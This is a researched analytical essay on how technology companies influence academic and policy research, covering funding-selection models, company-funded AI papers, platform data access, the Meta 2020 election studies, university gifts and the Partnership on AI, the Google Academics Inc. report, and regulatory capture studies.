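In the model, 20 researchers compare two options. Giving no drug works 50% of the time and giving the drug works 45% of the time, but the researchers do not know this. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better. She then uses her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from to update her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

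In the model, each researcher's method also has a random bias, so the drug may seem to succeed 50% of the time in one laboratory and 40% in another. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a replacement copies the method of someone already there, most often someone productive. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is.

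The more trials the company paid for, the less often the researchers settled on the better option. The company had no effect when all the researchers' methods agreed, because it then had nobody to select. Holman and Bruner also added a public funder that supported the most productive researchers. The researchers then chose the better option even less often, because company grants had helped make the researchers it favoured productive. When the public funder ignored company-funded work, the researchers reached the right answer much more often.

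Selection by funding therefore depends on disagreement over methods, and a regulator can weaken this selection by prescribing how companies must test a product. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit companies' influence in this way. However, the prescribed test has to be good, and in the case of the heart drugs, the companies were trying to influence which test was chosen. Research on the social effects of AI has no comparable agreed test.

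The model probably overstates the effect. Researchers in the model accept each other's results without question and never argue about methods. Real cardiologists did argue, and company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were harmful. The model also assumes that the company knows every researcher's bias exactly, while a real company could only estimate it from past papers.

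### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also exploit disagreement between studies without funding any of them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a propagandist who passes other people's genuine results to policymakers but leaves out the inconvenient ones.

Here too, scientists compare two options. Everyone knows the first works half the time. The second works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists have to discover this, and the policymakers start out doubting it. The policymakers run no studies. They hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who sees every study and forwards only those in which the second option succeeded less than half the time.

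Misleading studies turn up by chance. If each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies of the better option will show fewer than five successes, so 20 scientists testing it would give the propagandist about five misleading studies per round. In many of Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

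They describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief in the better option changes in each round as follows:

new belief = old belief × S × P

S is the effect of the scientists' evidence and is always greater than 1. P is the effect of the propagandist's selection and is always less than 1. If S × P is less than 1, the policymaker's beliefs move away from the truth, and a longer scientific debate gives the propagandist more time to move them further.

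Larger studies weaken the propagandist most directly. With 100 trials per study instead of ten, the share of misleading results falls from 26% to about 13%, and with 1,000 trials it is below one in a thousand. Misleading results are also rarer when the real difference between the options is larger. If the better option works 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-trial studies will mislead. Policymakers also do better if they listen to more scientists. But adding scientists to the field often leaves policymakers worse off if they consult the same number as before, because the extra studies give the propagandist more to choose from.

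In a second version, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour the better option, but splitting those trials into 1,000 separate studies would produce about 450 failures that the propagandist could publish alone. Journalists can cause a milder problem by accident. When a simulated journalist reported one study from each side for balance, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly.

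The policymakers in these simulations do not consider why they were sent a study. Real regulators often know when a study came from a company and can discount it, or they can commission a review of all the evidence. Weatherall and colleagues say their model shows that the strategy can work, and they use historical evidence to argue that it did work for tobacco. They add that the two strategies strengthen each other, because funding the right researchers produces more favourable results to share.

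### Company money in AI conference papers

AI research meets the conditions in Holman and Bruner's model because its researchers use many methods, their careers depend on publishing, and companies choose whom to support. Gnewuch and Ruas provide the largest dataset for checking whether company-funded work looks different. They counted funders and traced what the 49,811 conference papers cited and who cited them.

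| Funding that the paper names | Papers | Median citations received | Share of references to ten leading fields | Average age of works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 77% | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 75% | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 72% | 5.03 years |

The citation gap is large, and it matters for which questions are studied because younger researchers learn from widely read papers. The medians measure this gap better than the study's shares of highly cited papers, because Gnewuch and Ruas set a different threshold for each group, using an index that rises with the number of papers. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, and a publicly funded one needed 893. The data also do not show that company money caused the citations. For example, companies release widely used software and models, which other researchers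 cite.

Company-funded papers were the least insular of the three groups when measured by how strongly they favoured citing their own kind, although the study's title also refers to their "greater insularity", meaning that they mostly cite each other. They cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average for all groups, but publicly funded papers and papers without funding favoured their own kind even more strongly.

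Companies did not concentrate their money on particular branches of AI either. Language processing and computer vision, the largest fields in the sample, accounted for 31% and 27% of company-funded papers, compared with about 28% and 27% of all papers. All three groups drew on the same four main fields, although publicly funded papers leaned more towards theory. The works they cited differed in age by about three months.

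The direct effect of company money is also limited by how much research it funds. Suppose the field in the worked example publishes 90 papers without company support, half with each method, and a company pays for ten more that all use the method that seldom finds harm. The share reporting harm falls from 50% to 47%. Counting the company's papers twice, to allow for their extra citations, lowers it to about 45%. Unacknowledged support and the training of students would increase the effect, but public funders still do much to offset it as long as they do not simply reward researchers whose productivity came from company support.

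### Did company money turn fairness into a technical problem?

Some critics say that company money has turned fairness in AI ethics research into a technical problem that engineers can solve within a product. For example, a technical study of software that scores job applicants from video interviews might test whether it makes equal numbers of mistakes about men and women, and suggest a correction. Another study might examine whether employers should score people's faces and voices at all. The company selling the software can use the first study to improve it, but might have to withdraw it because of the second.

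Gnewuch and Ruas cannot settle this, because both studies would fall under the same broad field in their data. Their results lend some indirect support to a rival explanation, that computer scientists prefer technical problems whoever pays them. Eight of the ten fields that company-funded papers cited most were in computer science, and the other two groups of papers cited those ten fields almost as heavily.

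*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* surveyed 100 language-processing papers from 2022. The 50 papers by academics alone contained 36 claims to have beaten the best previous score on a standard test, and the 44 papers with company authors contained 33. Only three of the 100 papers were about ethics. The survey also quotes a finding from interviews with researchers in the field that better test scores are the only results reviewers accept without further justification. A young researcher who wants to publish therefore has reason to turn fairness into a test score, even if she has no contact with technology companies.

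These explanations are compatible, however, because companies can favor researchers who prefer technical work only if such researchers already exist. It is plausible but unproven that company money has made technical work more common than it would otherwise have been. Testing this would require sorting fairness papers by type of research question, comparing those with and without company money, and following researchers from before their first company grant.

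### Access to data, models and computing

Companies can choose which researchers receive their data, as well as their money. A study of how Facebook's algorithm affects its users needs data that only Meta, Facebook's owner, holds. In most other sciences, a researcher who turns down a company's grant can look for the same evidence elsewhere.

Social media companies gave researchers broad access to their data in the mid-2010s, through interfaces that let outside software request posts automatically. They cut back this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts. X ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they held or pay $42,000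 a month.

Even when a company grants access, its terms can affect the findings. Platforms usually require researchers to delete any post that the platform itself has removed, so their data will understate how much harmful material users saw. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for data. After several papers had appeared, they learned that the data omitted a large share of the users it should have covered. There is no sign that Facebook did this deliberately, but outsiders had no other source to check the data against.

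A current project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, gives four laboratories data on teenagers' use of Instagram. The laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's researchers had found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. The four laboratories could not discover such a pattern, however honest and careful they were.

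AI researchers also depend on companies for models and computing power. Of the 100 papers in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large amount of data and available for others to adapt. Companies had made nearly all of these models. Training a model with 11 billion parameters, a modest size even in 2023, cost well over $1.3 million. Companies' share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

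This reliance does not always give companies control. Once a company has released a model for download, it cannot easily stop researchers from studying it or publishing an unwelcome result. It has much more power over a model that runs only on its own servers, because it can change the model, limit what researchers may do with it or close their accounts. In both cases the company has already chosen the training data and design, and few academics can afford to build an alternative for comparison. According to the survey, its figures measure reliance and do not prove that companies have captured the field.

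### Meta and the 2020 US election

The largest test of research that depends on a company's permission began in spring 2020, when Meta agreed to let academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, two professors with existing ties to the company, led the academic side and chose their team from researchers who had taken part in Social Science One. They planned 17 papers with Meta's researchers, and the first four appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

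The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed 41 participants. Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the papers. Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke its legal obligations. The academics could switch off existing features or replace the usual feed with posts in reverse chronological order, but Meta refused to let them invent new features, such as a better algorithm, and test whether these reduced polarisation.

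Meta paid for the research and held the raw data. The academics took no money from the company. They also declined to become temporary employees, Times Higher Education reported, and so gave up direct access to the data. Without that access, they relied more on Meta's researchers, whose code they could check and whose analyses they could watch on a shared screen.

The academics working on one paper asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said such data could have been available, since another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

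Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. Wagner pointed out that this order could be innocent, because experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. Early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that the platforms' key features did not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Both Wagner and *Science* objected that he had gone beyond the findings.

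Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. In a more favourable account in Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and several researchers said that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the refusals Wagner described to Hendrix, unless they refer to the analysis and not to the choice of experiments.

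#### The emergency measures

The most serious criticism came a year later and concerned an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they compared people who saw Facebook's usual feed with people who saw posts in reverse chronological order. The usual feed contained 40.9% less material from untrustworthy sources, and the change of feed had no detectable effect on polarisation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the first group had not really seen the usual feed, because Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The paper by Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

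Bagchi and colleagues used another dataset from Meta to count views of news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets over a longer period. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% while the emergency measures were probably in force. They concluded that the measures might explain much of the difference Guess and colleagues had found.

If the emergency measures cut the untrustworthy share of the usual feed by 24% and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the usual feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy material than the chronological one, instead of 40.9% less. The algorithm would still have reduced misinformation, but only about half as much. This is a rough illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the dates do not match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also note that false claims surged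 after the election, which could mean the measures cut the untrustworthy share by more than 24%.

The criticism also applies to the result on polarisation, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. It therefore cannot show how the ordinary version affects people's attitudes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* likens the emergency measures to fitting filters to a factory's chimneys only while somebody is measuring its pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the data well, but it is unfair if it implies that Meta meant to distort the results, since the company had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election.

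Guess and colleagues had warned in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. *Science* still decided that readers needed a more prominent warning. It published the criticism with an editorial saying that the emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

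Later work by the collaboration supported part of the criticism. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer et al., 2024), published in December 2024, described how posts had spread during the election. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, exposure to misinformation generally fell when Facebook was moderating most intensively. David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that the measures "had pretty dramatic effects" but that the researchers could not say which of them had mattered. The academics were thus willing to publish results that complicated the earlier message, but four years after the election they could not fully explain what Meta had done to its platform while they were studying it.

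#### A method that needs the company's consent

Other critics question whether these experiments could have detected the harms people worry about. Participants changed their use of Facebook for a few weeks or months after years on the platform, while their friends carried on as before. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials rest on assumptions that social media easily violates, especially for effects on a whole society. Trials tend to find small effects or none, while observational studies often find worrying associations. Observational studies have weaknesses too, because heavy social media users may differ from other people in many ways.

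This resembles the dispute over heart drugs. Researchers disagree in good faith about methods, and one method is more likely to produce results that a company would welcome. For social media, that method is the experiment, which has usually required the company's cooperation. Many social scientists and journals already preferred experiments, so Meta did not have to persuade them. It increased the output of one side of the argument, as the sponsor does in the worked example, by opening its platform to experiments while restricting the data that other methods need.

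Researchers can weaken this form of control by running experiments without the company. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a commentary by Tucker, who had led the Meta project, and Jenny Allen. They were responding to a study in which researchers reordered posts in people's feeds by how much partisan hostility the posts expressed, and found that this altered polarisation. Meta had refused to allow new interventions of this sort in 2020. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) still counts company collaborations among the largest and most consequential social media experiments. Outsiders who rearrange a feed also cannot see the company's internal records.

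## Company-funded institutes, conferences and policy advice

Technology companies, like the tobacco companies before them, can benefit from funding academic research even if their money does not change the findings. Suppose a company gives a university $5 million for a centre on AI ethics and never asks to see a paper. Suppose also that the centre's director writes all her own work and holds the same views she held before the gift. The university's name still makes the company look like a responsible participant in the debate. The director can hire staff and has time to sit on government committees, so a legislator looking for an expert on AI will easily find her. The company can later quote her work to a regulator, who will probably trust it more than a brief from the company's lawyers.

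Contact, attempted influence and successful influence each need different evidence, though critics often describe all three as influence on policy. A gift to a centre, or a professor's talk at a government event, shows only contact. If a lobbyist emails a sponsored paper to an official, the company has tried to influence a decision. It has succeeded only if the official decides differently as a result, which outsiders can rarely find out.

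### Gifts to universities

In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Two months later Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on "fairness in AI" with the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science. The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) mentions both as part of a wave of company ethics initiatives. *This research was sponsored by Amazon* (Auslender, 2020) reported several more gifts.

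| Company | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Technical University of Munich | $7.5 million | AI ethics institute |
| Amazon | Joint programme with the National Science Foundation | $20 million in all | Research on fairness in AI |
| IBM | University of Notre Dame | $20 million | Ethics laboratory |
| Google | University of Oxford | £17 million | Research, partly on AI ethics |
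| Amazon | Columbia University | $5 million over five years | AI research centre |
| Qualcomm, Google and Amazon | Global Antitrust Institute, George Mason University | $2.9 million, $500,000 and $225,000 | Support for the institute |

Funding a centre can improve a company's reputation before the centre has produced any research. When Columbia announced its Amazon-funded centre, the dean of engineering said that the collaboration would "advance AI in a way that is responsible, effective, and beneficial to society". The gifts to the Global Antitrust Institute had a different kind of benefit. The institute often hosts regulators and judges from around the world, so a company that might face an antitrust case was helping to pay for events attended by the kind of people who would decide it.

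Amazon's programme with the National Science Foundation also put a government agency's name beside the company's, on a topic that suited the company. In 2018 the public learned that Amazon was selling facial recognition to police departments, and in 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned the technology. The people who write the call for proposals and pick the winners determine whether a fairness programme supports research that argues for a ban as well as work on technical corrections. We can't tell who they are from the size of Amazon's gift, or from the size of Facebook's in Munich. On their own, the sums in the table show only that the companies had contact with the recipients.

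### The MIT Media Lab and the Partnership on AI

Rodrigo Ochigame, who wrote the essay in The Intercept, had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, led by the lab's director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame left in August 2019, after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In the essay, Ochigame argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. In Ochigame's view, companies could accept voluntary principles or mild rules requiring technical adjustments, but not laws that banned a profitable product, and talk of ethics kept the discussion on voluntary principles and mild rules.

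Ito helped run a $27 million fund for AI ethics based at MIT and Harvard. Most of the money came from the technology investors Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was a member of Microsoft's board. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept.) The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI.

Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. Universities and civil society groups, including the Media Lab, also joined. The Partnership calls itself a "multistakeholder body" and denies being a lobbying organisation. But in November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. The staff wrote that "there is room to impact this legislation".

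Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated bias as a technical flaw that better data could fix. Their research had led them to oppose these risk scores altogether, partly because the scores rely on records of arrests and convictions, which reflect the behavior of police as well as defendants. The final version still set out requirements for using the scores responsibly, but it added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ito complained to a hedge fund manager that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but his lab remained a member.

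Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was the Partnership's first co-chair, did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. According to the essay, both men said at a meeting in January 2019 that their original intentions had been nobler than the "whitewashing" that the promotion of AI ethics had become.

The emails show that a company-founded body tried to influence legislation and used its academic members' names to do so, but not that the statement changed the law. The companies' motive is not obvious, because none of the major firms in the Partnership sold risk scores for bail decisions. They may have cared more about the precedent. If better data could make a disputed algorithm acceptable in court, the same argument would help to defend facial recognition, a market in which all five founders operated.

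Access Now, a digital rights organisation, also became dissatisfied with the Partnership on AI and resigned in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. This complaint concerns civil society's lack of influence over the companies and does not show that the companies influenced governments through the Partnership.

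Ochigame's larger claim, that a corporate lobby created the whole field of AI ethics, is weaker. Ochigame traces research on algorithmic fairness to a 2012 paper by computer scientists at Microsoft, and accepts that its lead author, Cynthia Dwork, had a sincere interest in the problem of discrimination. Not every recipient of company funding supported the industry's positions, either. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded New York University's AI Now Institute. In 2025 AI Now announced the launch of a "People's AI Action Plan", through which a coalition of civil society groups set out to oppose the White House's industry-backed policy.

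### Conference sponsorship

Companies also sponsor the conferences where computer scientists publish most of their work. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, collected the sponsors of 172 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024 and found that 168 had at least one corporate sponsor during that period. Fewer than a fifth of the 3,474 sponsoring companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships. Between 2015 and 2024, sponsorship grew greatly in machine learning and computer vision but little in the theory of computation. One computer vision conference had more than 100 sponsors in 2017.

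Sponsors spend most in the fields where they hire, which suggests that most of them want to recruit staff and advertise to researchers. Wang treats sponsorship as a company's public endorsement of a conference and uses it to rank conferences by quality. Critics of ethics conferences think the conferences, in turn, make their sponsors look socially responsible.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of three conferences that publish research on the harms of algorithms, including FAccT. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the fund at MIT and Harvard were among FAccT's early sponsors. Yet Birhane and colleagues published their own attack on the industry at FAccT, and Abdalla and Abdalla presented their comparison with tobacco at one of the other two conferences. Sponsorship has evidently not kept strong criticism off the programme, though nobody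 can tell how many papers researchers decided not to write.

Meetings that officials attend matter more for policy. In January 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US privacy and antitrust law, held PrivacyCon, an event meant to inform its policies with research. The Intercept found that 23 of the 41 speakers had financial ties to Google, and that 13 of the 19 papers had authors with such ties. Only two papers disclosed a tie. Lorrie Cranor, the FTC's chief technologist, gave the closing remarks. She had received a gift of about $350,000 from Google for her research at Carnegie Mellon University.

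Cranor replied that she acknowledged funders in the papers they had paid for, and that press releases had announced most of the Google money. Alessandro Acquisti, also of Carnegie Mellon, argued that it would be "nearly fraudulent" to list a funder that had not paid for the work. Nick Feamster of Princeton, who had received more than $1.5 million in research support from Google, pointed out that his talk described security flaws in a thermostat made by Nest, which Google owned. Another speaker with Google funding presented data that contradicted the company's claims about targeted advertising.

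PrivacyCon therefore shows how hard it had become for a regulator to hear from privacy researchers without ties to Google, but not that Google shaped what the speakers said. Paul Ohm, a law professor, proposed that every panel include at least one speaker without company funding.

Google took a more active part in conferences at George Mason University, whose Law and Economics Center held events on competition among search engines while the FTC was investigating the company. According to the Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc.* (2017), emails released under open-records laws show that Google gave money for one conference, suggested speakers whom it funded and urged the organisers to invite FTC officials likely to be working on the investigation. Google's lobbyists also concealed their role from the academics they proposed. The emails show that Google influenced who spoke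 to the regulators, but how the regulators responded is unknown.

### The 329 papers in "Google Academics Inc."

*Google Academics Inc.* is best known for its claim that Google had "in some way funded" 329 papers on public policy between 2005 and 2017. The papers covered subjects such as antitrust, privacy, copyright and net neutrality, and few were about AI. The Google Transparency Project, which published the report, was part of the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit advocacy group.

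The group built its list from conference programmes, CVs and three kinds of search on Google Scholar. The first was for policy papers that winners of Google awards had published after the year of their first award. The second was for phrases such as "grant from Google". The third was for other policy papers by authors the group had already found, in which they had not mentioned the company.

| | Direct funding | Indirect funding | Total |
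|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 94 | 19 | 113 |
| Not acknowledged | 85 | 131 | 216 |
| Total | 179 | 150 | 329 |

The original table has 29 where this one has 19, but only 19 fits the totals. "Direct" means that Google had funded an author at some point, and "indirect" means that an author worked for or had links to an organisation that Google had funded. The group reported that authors failed to disclose direct funding in 26% of cases, which is 85 of all 329 papers. This understates the result, because only 179 papers had direct funding, and 85 is 47% of those.

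The percentages are a poor guide to how often academics disclose Google's money in general. One search could find only papers with an acknowledgement and another looked for papers without one, so the percentages depend partly on how thorough the group was in each search. "Not acknowledged" also includes papers that Google had not paid for. A professor who won an award in 2008 and wrote about copyright in 2016 would count as failing to disclose, although by Acquisti's standard she had nothing to declare.

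The group says that the overwhelming majority of the papers supported Google's positions, but it gives no count and does not compare them with other papers, so it cannot show that funding influenced them. It also found that antitrust papers peaked in 2012, during the FTC's investigation, but independent scholars would also have had good reason to write about Google and antitrust that year.

Its claim that Google-funded authors created an "echo chamber" by citing each other does not fit its own data. The 329 Google-funded papers were cited nearly 6,000 times. More than 4,600 papers without Google funding cited at least one of them, and 783 of those cited more than one. Papers without Google funding therefore made at least 5,383 of the citations, or about nine in ten.

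#### Errors and objections

Press coverage made the claim stronger. *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers* (Vanian, 2017) summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the list and began by saying that Google had paid professors to write papers supporting its views. But the list included papers that criticised Google and papers by people it had never funded.

Academics complained, and three days after the original report the group responded with the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*. It removed two papers by Annemarie Bridy, whose post at a Google-funded Stanford centre was unpaid. It admitted that two other authors had disclosed their funding, and that it had counted two researchers' Google fellowships as funding for papers published before the fellowships began. One of those papers stayed on the list because a co-author had held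 an earlier fellowship. Ohm pointed out that the group had also missed his centre at Georgetown, which Google supported.

Most of the other objections were about what should count as funding. Barbara van Schewick of Stanford said her salary and research money came from the law school's general budget, not from Google's $2 million gift to her centre. The group replied that a gift to one part of a university frees funds for another. Former holders of small student fellowships objected to being listed years later. Readers who accept these objections can exclude all the indirect funding, which still leaves 179 papers.

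Google's *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* called the list "highly misleading" because it included work by any organisation that Google had ever supported. Google said it required grant recipients to disclose its funding and that many academics on the list had criticised it. It also pointed out that the Campaign for Accountability would not name its corporate funders, and that the only known one was Oracle, a software company then running a lobbying campaign against Google. The Intercept had reported Oracle's support in 2016. The Campaign said its funders had no bearing on its work.

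Google's point is fair. Oracle paid for research that suited it, through an organization that asked others to disclose such payments. That is a reason to check the list, and academics who did so found some errors. Readers of a Google-funded paper have the same reason to check it, if they know who paid for it.

#### How Google used the papers

The documents about individual cases are more informative than the totals. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, quoted David Balto, a former FTC official, in written answers to a Senate committee examining the company's market power. Schmidt did not say that Google had paid for Balto's paper. In 2012 Google's outside lawyer cited a study by Einer Elhauge of Harvard in a letter to the FTC's chairman, also without mentioning that Google had paid Elhauge. In 2013 a Google lobbyist sent a White House technology official an opinion piece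 by Balto.

In these cases the company tried to influence policy. It paid a scholar, the scholar wrote in its favour, and the company passed the work to officials as if it were independent. The FTC closed its investigation in early 2013, but these documents don't show that the papers contributed to that decision.

Google was also involved in some of the research it funded. In 2011 Derek Slater, a Google policy manager, approved $40,000 for Michael Carrier of Rutgers to study copyright and innovation. The grant was "unrestricted", but Slater and Google's copyright counsel helped Carrier write his interview questions. Carrier disclosed Google's support in the resulting paper.

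Daniel Crane, a law professor at Michigan, declined Google's repeated offers of a grant to write about "search neutrality", the idea that a search engine should not favour its owner's products, because he preferred to work alone. He then wrote a paper sceptical of search neutrality and sent Google a draft for comment, and the company invited him to present it. He later said he had also spoken to companies opposed to Google. He reached Google's position without its money, so a grant to him would have been another case of selection by funding.

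In October 2020, according to the New Statesman, a leaked document showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" against the European Commission's proposals to increase competition in digital advertising. The document is direct evidence of Google's intent, but it does not show whether the academics knew of the plan or whether it worked.

### Company ties in AI policy papers

Researchers with company ties also write advice for governments on AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 authors, argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that this standard can delay rules that would produce the evidence, such as reporting requirements, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar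 arguments to postpone regulation.

They also found that five of the 17 authors had company roles that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl. Future AI rules might affect all of these companies. In October 2024 a note was added to the article, stating that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the views were personal. Casper and colleagues consider this inadequate because it names neither the authors nor the companies, and describe the ties as "conveniently hidden".

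Anyone could look up a role such as founding a well-known company, so "hidden" is too strong a word for it. But a legislator's assistant who saw only a list of universities would have had no reason to look. The note is the closest the authors came to a reply, and it acknowledges the affiliations without answering the argument for naming them. In 2025, all five also co-wrote a successor article in *Science*, which asks its authors to declare recent interests.

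These ties do not show that companies shaped the article's advice. The other 12 authors signed it, and it also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, which companies might not welcome. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single group.

### Measuring influence on regulation

Birhane and colleagues tried to map the industry's overall interference in regulation. They used earlier research and weekly discussions of the news to list 27 "mechanisms" of capture, meaning ways an industry can bend regulation to its own benefit. The list includes lobbying, private meetings, officials moving to company jobs, sponsoring events and funding research. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

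Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were a sample of Reuters reports on AI regulation from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The choice of articles made a large difference to the results, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample.

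The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on. The definitions are also broad enough that a company breaking a privacy law counts as capture, and so does a government repeating an industry argument, even if the official making it believes it for good reasons.

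The 249 instances are cases that journalists reported and the researchers classed as capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or whether its mechanisms change regulation. Their list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it cannot support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

They cite one claim of actual influence, from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying. The group concluded from documents it had obtained that technology companies had weakened safety obligations in the EU's AI rules through direct pressure, covert groups and "tech-funded experts". If the group is right, company-funded experts helped to change a law, but its conclusion does not separate their effect from that of ordinary lobbying.

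Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested more systematically whether companies use public comments to flood regulators with favourable research. US agencies usually have to invite such comments before they make a rule. Tran and colleagues extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work.

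Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But their method would miss much of the chain described here. They sorted comments by sender and did not record who had funded the senders or the research they cited, so a comment from a Google-funded university centre counts as a university's. They also left out attachments, where a company might put a study it had sponsored.

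They also could not see what regulators did with the evidence, because many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A sponsored paper cited in an official document may therefore have had no effect on the rule.

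## Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

A company has much more direct power over its own staff than over the academics it funds. Google's researchers need its permission to publish, whereas professors with Google grants usually do not. The best-documented dispute over that permission preceded the departures of the two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021.

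Mitchell had moved to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed the team the next year. Gebru joined her as co-leader in 2018, already well known for a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, which found that commercial software for detecting the gender of faces was nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. The team grew to about a dozen people and helped bring about some changes to Google's products that outside critics would have found hard to achieve. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the team got Gmail's suggested replies to stop assuming that an engineer was a man. It also helped persuade Google to limit a face recognition service to public figures, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose.

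### How Google reviewed its researchers' papers

Google required a prepublication review of every paper before its researchers could submit or publish it. Researchers sent their drafts through an internal system called PubApprove. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that the standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets, a kind of check that has little to do with whether the company likes a paper's conclusions.

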